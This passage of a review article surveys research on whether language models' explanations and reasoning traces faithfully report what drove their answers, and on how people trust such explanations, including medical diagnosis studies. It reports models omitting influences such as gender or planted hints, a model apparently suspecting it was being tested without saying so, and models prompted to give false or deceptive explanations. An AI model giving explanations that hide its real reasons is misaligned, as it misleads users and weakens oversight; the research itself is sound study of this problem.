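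They also tested how much the trace helps a reader judge whether an answer was tailored. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, read the conversations and rated how far each answer had been tailored. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when it had both the trace and the answer. Removing the trace lowered this by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came through a tool. The trace therefore gave a capable reader very little information about this influence beyond what was already clear from the answer.

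### Comparing what mattered with what the explanation mentions

Planting a hint tests one influence that the researchers chose in advance. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that covers every factor in a question. In the paper's introductory example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never gender. After the swap, one explanation praised the older applicant's life experience, although the model had usually preferred the younger applicant when the older one was a man.

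The method starts with a second language model, which lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages and genders, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed at a time. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version. A concept's *causal effect* is how far changing it shifts the distribution of answers, averaged over the *K* changes tried:

$$\mathrm{CE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{y}P_k(y)\,\ln\frac{P_k(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

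*P*₀(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question, and *P*ₖ(*y*) is its probability after the *k*th change. The effect is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. For the nursing question, swapping the genders moved one answer's probability from 26% to 70% and the other's from 74% to 30%, so the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

The researchers compared this with how often the explanations implied that the concept mattered, which was 0% of the time for gender. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between these two numbers across all the concepts in the question. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in line with their effects, and a negative score means they tend to cite the concepts that mattered less. To get stable estimates from few responses, the researchers used a statistical model that pools information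 across similar concepts and questions.

| | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical licensing questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With only 30 questions of each type, the uncertainty is large. GPT-4o's medical score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65.

One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than anything else, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect. A doctor who used those explanations to decide what to double-check would have checked her vital signs instead of her mental state.

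Another question asked which of two volunteers, a rich man or a low-income man, was generally incompetent. All three models almost always declined to choose, and the GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the details about wealth, leaving the question just as ambiguous, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. Those details had apparently triggered safety training against stereotyping, which the explanations left out. GPT-3.5 scored highest overall on the bias questions, but its explanations more often hid actual bias, which is arguably worse than hiding a precaution.

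Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that change the input. Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a different answer doesn't always show that the edited concept mattered. A model may also answer from general knowledge when researchers delete information, or respond oddly to an unnatural question. Matton and colleagues partly address this objection by sampling many responses and making realistic edits, but they acknowledge that the model writing the edits sometimes makes mistakes.

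### Predicting the model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the premise that if an explanation accurately reports a model's criteria, reading it should help people predict the model's answers to related questions.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model might read a patient's description, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases. The similar cases came from real datasets on subjects such as health, income and staff turnover, and most differed from the original in at most two features.

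The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions of a model's answers are 70% accurate without explanations and 79% accurate with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with average gains between 11% and 37%. They helped most with diabetes cases (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%). Part of the shortfall arises because models sometimes answer the same question differently, and no explanation could make that variation predictable. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 36%, and even a perfect predictor would have gained only 78%.

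These averages hide some bad failures. For example, about 7% of explanations from leading models are highly misleading, which the researchers define as all five predictors getting the related answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a self-driving car had to continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve.

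Any sensible explanation might help with predictions, even one from an outsider. To find out whether models know something special about themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Predictions were worse with the substitutes:

| Family of models | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
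|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage held for every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. It counts against the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers. But the advantage is small, since a model with no inside knowledge provided about nine tenths of the benefit. A model might also explain itself slightly better without observing anything about itself, because the same habits shape both its answer and its explanation.

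The positive results here and the low disclosure rates for hints can both be correct. Suppose a model diagnoses heart patients mainly from their type of chest pain, and its explanations cite this, but in one case it adopts a diagnosis that a colleague suggested in the prompt. If its explanation for that case cites only the chest pain, it fails the hint test. It may still do well on the prediction test, because the related cases contain no such suggestion and the model does diagnose those mainly from chest pain. The two tests will tend to agree when the unmentioned factor varies across the related cases, as gender did for the nurses and the pedestrians.

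The hint test is therefore more useful for checking whether something improper influenced a particular answer, and the prediction test is more useful for judging how the model will treat similar cases. Neither establishes how the model works internally. For example, the model that added 36 and 59 claimed to have carried the one, and an observer who believed this would correctly predict its answers to similar sums.

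Mayne and colleagues argue that the hint test will become useless as hints stop changing models' answers. That may happen with crude hints, but models still switched answers in thousands of cases in Young's tests this year. The prediction test is also limited, because its main results cover only yes-or-no decisions about structured cases and the predictors were language models. People might benefit less from the same explanations.

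### Reading reasons from inside the model

Some researchers try to read a model's reasons from its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing each word, instead of relying on the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models at Anthropic to do this. One model turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

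In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a text description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". To test whether this was a real plan, the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and shifted the model's activation in the direction of the difference. About half the time, this worked and produced endings such as "a ferocious mouse". This is stronger evidence of a plan than a plausible description alone, because changing the supposed reason changed the output.

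The method has also revealed reasons that a model did not state. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts suggested that it had wrongly inferred the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not. In other cases the texts indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, though its output did not mention this.

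But these texts sometimes include demonstrably false details, because training rewards reconstruction rather than truth. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, a text might name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the texts for several neighbouring words. Like chatbot users, readers of these texts may therefore encounter fluent explanations that contain invented details.

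Other tools extract individual concepts instead of writing sentences. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how concepts develop inside a model as it writes its reasoning, and uses the pattern to flag unfaithful traces. The method outperformed earlier detectors on two sets of test cases. The paper describes the method's output as a diagnostic aid, not the true explanation of a model's behaviour.

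In December 2026 Lindsey similarly judged that Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although the company uses them as the basis for monitors on its deployed models.

### What a user can infer from an account of the system's reasons

If an account doesn't mention an influence, that is weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a woman asks an assistant that can read her email to assess a plan she favours. She thinks there is a 30% chance that her preference determined the verdict, and the assistant's account does not mention it. With *q* for her initial probability and *d* for the model's disclosure rate, and assuming that the model never reports an influence that wasn't there, her new probability should be

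$$P(\text{influenced}\mid\text{not mentioned})=\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}$$

If a model discloses 90% of the influences on its answers, close to the best rate in Young's tests, an explanation that doesn't mention a suspected influence lowers the probability that it affected the answer from 30% to 4%. At the 25% rate that Chen and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability falls only to 24%. Users seldom know the rate for their own system, and the rate for a final answer or a summary may be well below the rate for the full reasoning trace.

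An explanation deserves more weight when it mentions a dubious influence. If an assistant reports that it favoured a plan because the user did, its verdict gives her little reason to think the plan is good. When an explanation states general criteria, she can expect them to be some guide to how the system will treat similar cases, but they don't show whether the criteria are sound.

Even a perfect test of faithfulness would not show users which answers are right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how faithful models' reasoning was and whether their answers were correct, although models tended to be more uncertain about their less faithful answers.

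However, she can run a rough version of the researchers' test herself by asking again in a new conversation where the assistant can't see her email, or by describing the plan as one she opposes. A single reversal could be chance, but if the verdict reverses each time she tries this, her preference probably determined it, whatever reasons the assistant gave.

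## Experiments on showing users the system's reasoning

Most users will judge a system's answer by the reasoning it shows them, and few will ask the same question several times to find out what drove the answer.

To test whether faithful reasoning helps, researchers would have to compare how people respond to two explanations of the same answer that are alike in length and tone, where only one names what determined the answer. They could do this by planting a hint in the question. If adding a physics professor's opinion to the question about the carts changed the model's answer to "momentum", some participants could read an explanation that mentions the professor and others one that doesn't. Most experiments have instead varied the kind of reasoning people see, its flaws, its layout or its tone. These experiments show how people respond to text that looks like reasoning, whether or not it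 reports the system's own reasons.

### Traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues compared the kinds of explanation that chatbot users are most likely to see. They recruited high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

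There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it.

One problem was to evaluate an integral. R1's trace was a long solution that included re-deriving a rule to check whether it was always valid. The summary gave the main steps without the calculations between them. The one-sided explanation was a tidy derivation. The two-sided explanation gave a similar derivation in words, followed by reasons the answer might be wrong, although it was right.

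| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

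False trust is again the share of accepted answers that were wrong. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different accuracies, such as 53.1% for the answer alone and 57.5% for the summary, but the pattern is the same.)

Someone who guessed would be correct half the time, and people who saw only the answer did hardly better. The trace and the two-sided explanation each improved on this by about seven points, or one extra correct judgement for every 15 answers. For yes-or-no judgements, the AUC depends only on the two acceptance rates:

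$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of right answers accepted}-\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

People's score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.53 with the answer alone and 0.60 with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. Steyvers and colleagues measured about 0.60 with chatbots' ordinary explanations, so even the best explanations here left people poor at telling the two apart.

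Palod and colleagues found that, compared with showing the answer alone, showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. These results do not support the conclusion in their abstract that both traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". That description fits one-sided explanations better than traces, since they increased acceptance of wrong answers too.

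The group that saw only the answer also had the highest false trust, so none of the explanations increased false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute that group's score to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

It is unclear how a trace helped people who could not follow all the mathematics. Traces that end in wrong answers may contain more hesitation or changes of direction, which a reader could notice without knowing how to solve the problem. Palod and colleagues did not test this.

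The differences between the groups are also uncertain, since each group made only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers. The paper's significance tests compare every other group with the two-sided group, so none of them compares the trace with the answer alone. Of the twelve tests on people's judgements, two were significant at the 5% level. People judged answers more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests. People accepted 54% of wrong answers when shown the answer alone and 47% when shown the two-sided explanation, but this difference was not significant even without a correction (p = 0.156).

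Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations as a first step, comparing them to a peer review that lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and leaves someone else to decide. They say only two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. By their own figures, however, summaries also improved both, though by less.

The arguments against an answer may carry little information, because a model can raise similar doubts about almost any answer. For the integral, they were mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve a result. If such arguments mainly make readers warier, their value depends on how often the system is wrong. The two-sided highlights that Bansal and colleagues tested seem only to have made readers warier.

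The tie between traces and two-sided explanations likewise depends on the share of wrong answers. People accepted more right answers with the trace than with the two-sided explanation, but also more wrong ones, and these effects cancel out when half the answers are wrong. If the system were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

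Before seeing the AI's answer, participants also rated how well they knew each problem. When they thought they could solve it given more time, they were most accurate with the two-sided explanation (64%) and least accurate with the answer alone (47%). When they said they could not solve it, they were most accurate with the trace (59%), compared with 57% for the two-sided explanation and 47% for the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were most accurate with no explanation (80%). Each of these percentages is based on few judgements, so a new experiment could easily produce a different order.

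### Flaws that readers notice or miss

The traces in that experiment had whatever flaws R1 happened to produce, but for *Critical or Compliant?*, researchers planted flaws of known kinds. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's verdict. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had written sound reasoning for each case. The researchers left some of it intact and changed the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

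People first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

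Missing steps were by far the hardest flaws to notice. People reported errors in 15.5% of the sound reasoning, and removing a step raised that rate by only 24 percentage points. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice a gap they have to work out what should have filled it. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

Missing steps may be common in practice. The researchers had GPT-5.2 examine reasoning from six models without planting any flaws in it, and it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. These rates depend on which steps a judge considers necessary, because every explanation leaves something out. When the researchers told a model to look for missing steps, it found 90% of the gaps they had planted but also objected to half of the sound reasoning.

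Trust was almost a point lower for reasoning with a contradiction than for sound reasoning, as it should be if trust is well founded. The drop came mostly from people who noticed the flaw. People therefore did not simply trust any reasoning whose verdict they shared, contrary to what the paper's abstract suggests. Trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82), but the experiment can't show which affected the other.

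Ordinary readers would probably miss more errors than the participants did, because the researchers asked everyone about errors before asking about trust, which could have alerted participants that there might be errors to find. The experiment also used moral verdicts, on which people can reasonably differ, so it tests whether trust tracks the quality of the reasoning but not whether it tracks the accuracy of the answers.

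The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, which was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "obvious"). Participants reported errors in 50% of the hedged reasoning, 47% of the neutral and 41% of the confident. Average trust was 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively, differences that could be due to chance. Confident wording therefore seems to have made people less critical without making them more trusting. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, a more confident tone raised people's confidence, perhaps because they had fewer opinions of their own about trivia and physics than about moral questions.

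The effect of tone on error detection may be smaller than it looks. The three percentages are close to the average for sound and flawed reasoning combined, and well below the average for flawed reasoning alone, so they appear to include sound cases, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Part of the drop under a confident tone may therefore be a drop in false alarms.

### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

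A trace is usually continuous text, but a developer could arrange the same reasoning to make it easier to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and general-knowledge problems in each format and kept the 27 problems that it got right every time. They then planted a single wrong calculation or assumption in some of the solutions.

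The researchers recruited 50 participants in university classes. The participants looked for the planted errors in one problem, rated their trust in solutions to another, and at the end chose the format they liked best.

| Format | Preferred it overall | False alarms on sound solutions | Found the planted error | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
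| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The plan was the most popular format, but people who read one found the planted error only 57% of the time, compared with 95.5% for plain steps, and raised more false alarms. A plan adds text that describes the solution without carrying it out, which may have drawn readers' attention away from the calculations. When Lim and colleagues asked people how much they would rely on each format, plain steps ranked first, so the reliance ratings matched performance better than overall preferences did.

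Subproblems fit the pattern less well. People found nearly as many errors in them as in plain steps, but also saw more nonexistent errors in them than in any other format. In the final survey, they most often named subproblems as the format that best helped them evaluate the reasoning critically and locate errors.

Most of these percentages are based on only about 25 judgements, because each person checked each format once and roughly half of the solutions contained an error. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to two and five people. The 38-point gap between plain steps and plans in finding errors is much harder to attribute to chance.

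Unlike chatbot users, participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, some with errors and some without, so they could have found a mistake by comparing versions. The researchers also planted only errors that were visible in a particular step. Participants never had to notice a missing step, which was the flaw people caught least often in the moral scenarios.

### What readers take a trace to show

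After each answer, Palod and colleagues asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped participants understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. But R1 had not written either of the two highest-scoring kinds of explanation. People seem to have felt they understood R1's process when they had read a clear argument for its answer, which means they were judging how plausible the text was rather than how faithfully it described that process.

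That feeling of understanding affected their judgements. People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. People who found it unhelpful accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. The paper's figures imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones, so an unhelpful trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer. But the difference was far too small to justify accepting 87% of the answers with helpful traces.

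Readers may also misunderstand how the steps of a trace are connected. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could identify which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later ones. They determined the correct answers counterfactually, by estimating how a later step would have differed without an earlier one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time.

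This experiment compared what readers believed about a model's process with measurements of that process, though it did not vary how faithful the reasoning was between groups. The low scores weaken the case for using a trace as an account of the system's reasons, even when the trace does affect the answer. For example, a user might lower her confidence in an answer because she spots a dubious assumption in the third step of the trace. The later steps may not have depended on that assumption, and another one she overlooked may have determined the answer.

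A user can still treat the system's reasoning trace as an argument if she can check its steps. The trace is harder to use when she can't check them and instead wants to know whether the model approached the problem sensibly.

Readers agree only weakly about which steps matter. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the final answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats. It was lowest for the template format, although that format was the best at helping people notice where the reasoning changed direction. Headings and stages can show how a solution is organized without making clear what the answer depends on.

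### Deliberately false reasons

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, came closest to varying faithfulness itself. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing headlines with the help of an AI assistant. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested the headlines and usually justified them. For some suggestions, the researchers had instructed the model to give a false explanation of its choice.

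When people rated the suggestions one at a time, their trust averaged nearly 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the kinds of response. When they ranked several responses side by side, they ranked those with false explanations lower. They also preferred responses with a real explanation to ones that only claimed the assistant had thought carefully, and some commented that such claims made it seem less trustworthy. Chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so the individual ratings are closer to ordinary use than the rankings.

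This result does not show that people can detect unfaithful reasoning when they have something to compare it with. A model that has to invent a false reason may write a less plausible one, and people may have ranked it lower for that. Sharma and colleagues varied whether the models were told to lie. They assumed that the models' ordinary justifications were true and acknowledge that they did not check, so some of the "honest" explanations may have been just as unfaithful as the false ones. Because the choice of headline is a matter of taste, the experiment also could not test whether people trusted the right answers more.

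In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) call an explanation "deceptive" if it argues for a wrong verdict. They had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, and people could change their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, which was prompted to complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because".

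GPT-3 generated an argument for whichever verdict it was given. Its honest and deceptive explanations both supported that verdict, and neither kind described how a system had reached it. The experiment varied whether the verdict was correct and whether an explanation came with it. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so style gave readers little help in telling them apart.

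Wrong verdicts alone raised people's ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered their ratings of true headlines by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations raised the ratings of false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered those of true headlines by a further 0.72. The explanations therefore made wrong verdicts more damaging, as they did with Bansal and colleagues' logic questions.

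Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, which is the result the paper's title refers to. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They suggest that the difference arose because false claims are more novel and emotional. A simpler reason may be that someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees.

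Readers were somewhat sensitive to the quality of the arguments. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. When a deceptive explanation for a false headline was invalid, people believed the headline less. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. GPT-3 is several generations old, and current models probably make fewer logical errors, which would give readers fewer such clues.

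*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier account of the research, includes a second group of participants who judged trivia. One of its examples is mislabelled. The researchers marked the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and labelled as deceptive an explanation that correctly said the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it. The mistake does not affect the results for headlines, but it shows how persuasive GPT-3's invented reason for the black colour (a paint "commonly known as matte black") could be, even to people who were checking the facts.

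The same paper reports that neither scores on a test of reflective thinking nor trust in AI explained who resisted deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation of it (p = 0.02). However, they rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may itself have made them feel knowledgeable.

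## Experiments with doctors and lay users in medical diagnosis

Medical training might protect doctors against false explanations better than feeling knowledgeable would. Two large medical experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on how much explanations help doctors. In one, written explanations made lay people follow an AI's mistakes more often and gave physicians no measurable benefit over the AI's prediction alone. In the other, radiologists who read step-by-step explanations made more correct diagnoses than radiologists who got only a short answer.

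### Explanations of skin diagnoses

Researchers often build explanations for medical AI without testing them on people. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to skin-cancer images. Only three of those studies measured its effect on human performance or confidence.

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026.

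The lay people had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. After a short lesson on warning signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders, each person judged 12 photographs. An image classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence score. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V.

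The classifier alone made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V its prediction and asked for a short list of reasons, limited to those GPT-4V was certain of. GPT-4V therefore wrote explanations supporting wrong predictions as well as right ones. Only the heat map was meant to show what the classifier had based its prediction on.

When people judged each photograph alone and then saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The preprint gives these changes, in percentage points:

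| What lay people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Same, with heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Same, with similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Same, with written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They came out ahead overall because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. If it were right with probability *a* and people responded in the same way, the written explanation and the bare prediction would be equally helpful when

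$$13.4a-21.1(1-a)=8.6a-14.6(1-a)$$

which gives *a* ≈ 0.58. Below that accuracy, lay people would do better without the explanation.

The evidence for this pattern is moderate. Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations led to an extra gain when the AI was right and an extra loss when it was wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own. The gap between the two cases, however, was significantly wider with written explanations (p = 0.035).

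Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features when explaining a classifier's diagnoses, but it often cited warning signs that were unclear or only partly present. In one case, the classifier labelled an abnormal-looking but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves had different shapes. A lay person could confirm the asymmetry in the photograph, but some harmless moles are also asymmetrical, so this check would not show whether the diagnosis was right. The highlighted phrases in Fok and Weld's film review example had the same limitation.

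Lay people's confidence rose by about two percentage points on average, whether they saw a written explanation or only the AI's prediction. But when the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy less well among people who read written explanations than among those who saw other kinds of advice.

### Whether vague explanations were more convincing

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article by Zewe from MIT's news office, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint supports a narrower claim, because the researchers classed an explanation as low quality if three dermatologists gave it an average score below 3 out of 5 for either correctness or informativeness. A low-quality explanation could therefore be vague, wrong or both.

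When the AI was right, lay people gained about 10 points more from low-quality text explanations than from low-quality visual ones (heat maps or similar photographs). The estimates also suggest that low-quality text helped people about 10 points more than high-quality text when the AI was right, but the preprint reports no significance test for that comparison, and the difference almost disappeared when the AI was wrong.

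Good explanations could also mislead. When the AI was wrong and the dermatologists had rated the explanations highly, lay people did 12 points worse with text than with heat maps (p = 0.033).

### Physicians' accuracy and confidence

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of 34 possible conditions, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, and typed up to three diagnoses for each. On their own, they got their first choice right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of the cases they saw.

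| What physicians saw | Change in accuracy of first choice | 95% confidence interval | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +25.8 | 16.8 to 34.9 | +1.8 |
| Same, with similar photographs | +21.0 | 11.2 to 30.7 | +2.4 |
| Same, with heat map | +21.6 | 12.7 to 30.5 | +2.8 |
| Same, with written explanation | +17.7 | 9.0 to 26.4 | +3.5 |

Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". That group did have the highest average, but its lead over the group given a written explanation could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. The researchers split the 153 physicians into eight groups, so each had only about 19 people on average.

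Confidence rose significantly only with heat maps and written explanations, but these increases did not differ significantly from the increase with the prediction alone.

Nearly all the physicians' gains came from cases the AI got right. When it was wrong, their accuracy changed by between 0 and 2 points, whatever they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. But the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to drop. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have deferred to the AI without lowering her score. Lay people started at around 70% on a question with two possible answers, so their accuracy could drop much more.

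One result suggests that written explanations helped physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 with no AI, and the benefit held when the AI was wrong. The researchers suspect that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder. However, the correlation seems to use one data point per physician. If so, more accurate physicians tended to be more confident, but a physician might still have been unable to tell which of her own diagnoses were right.

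### Advice before or after a first judgement

Some participants saw the AI's advice before they gave an answer, then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of people who had answered before seeing the advice. The differences were half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and neither was significant.

The preprint's abstract nevertheless says that showing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, says that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer". Both claims are based on the share of participants whom Xu and colleagues class as deferential. This share was on average 8 percentage points higher among lay people who saw the advice first, and 19 points higher among physicians who saw it first with a written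 explanation. Neither increase was significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

The measure of deference is also questionable. It counts people as deferential if they were right only on cases that the AI got right, and most people saw only two or three cases that it got wrong. A lay person who ignored the AI and guessed would get two such cases wrong a quarter of the time. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each would get both wrong 78% of the time. The measure therefore reflects lack of knowledge as well as deference, which may be why the lay people it classed as deferential had been less accurate on their own (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others).

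The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues remains better evidence that people should answer before they see advice, although answering first did not prevent overreliance in the loan experiment.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reported an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of the same 20 patients, based on a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images.

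The cases came from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers drew a random sample of its radiology cases, had three radiologists rate their difficulty, and left out those that seemed too easy or too hard.

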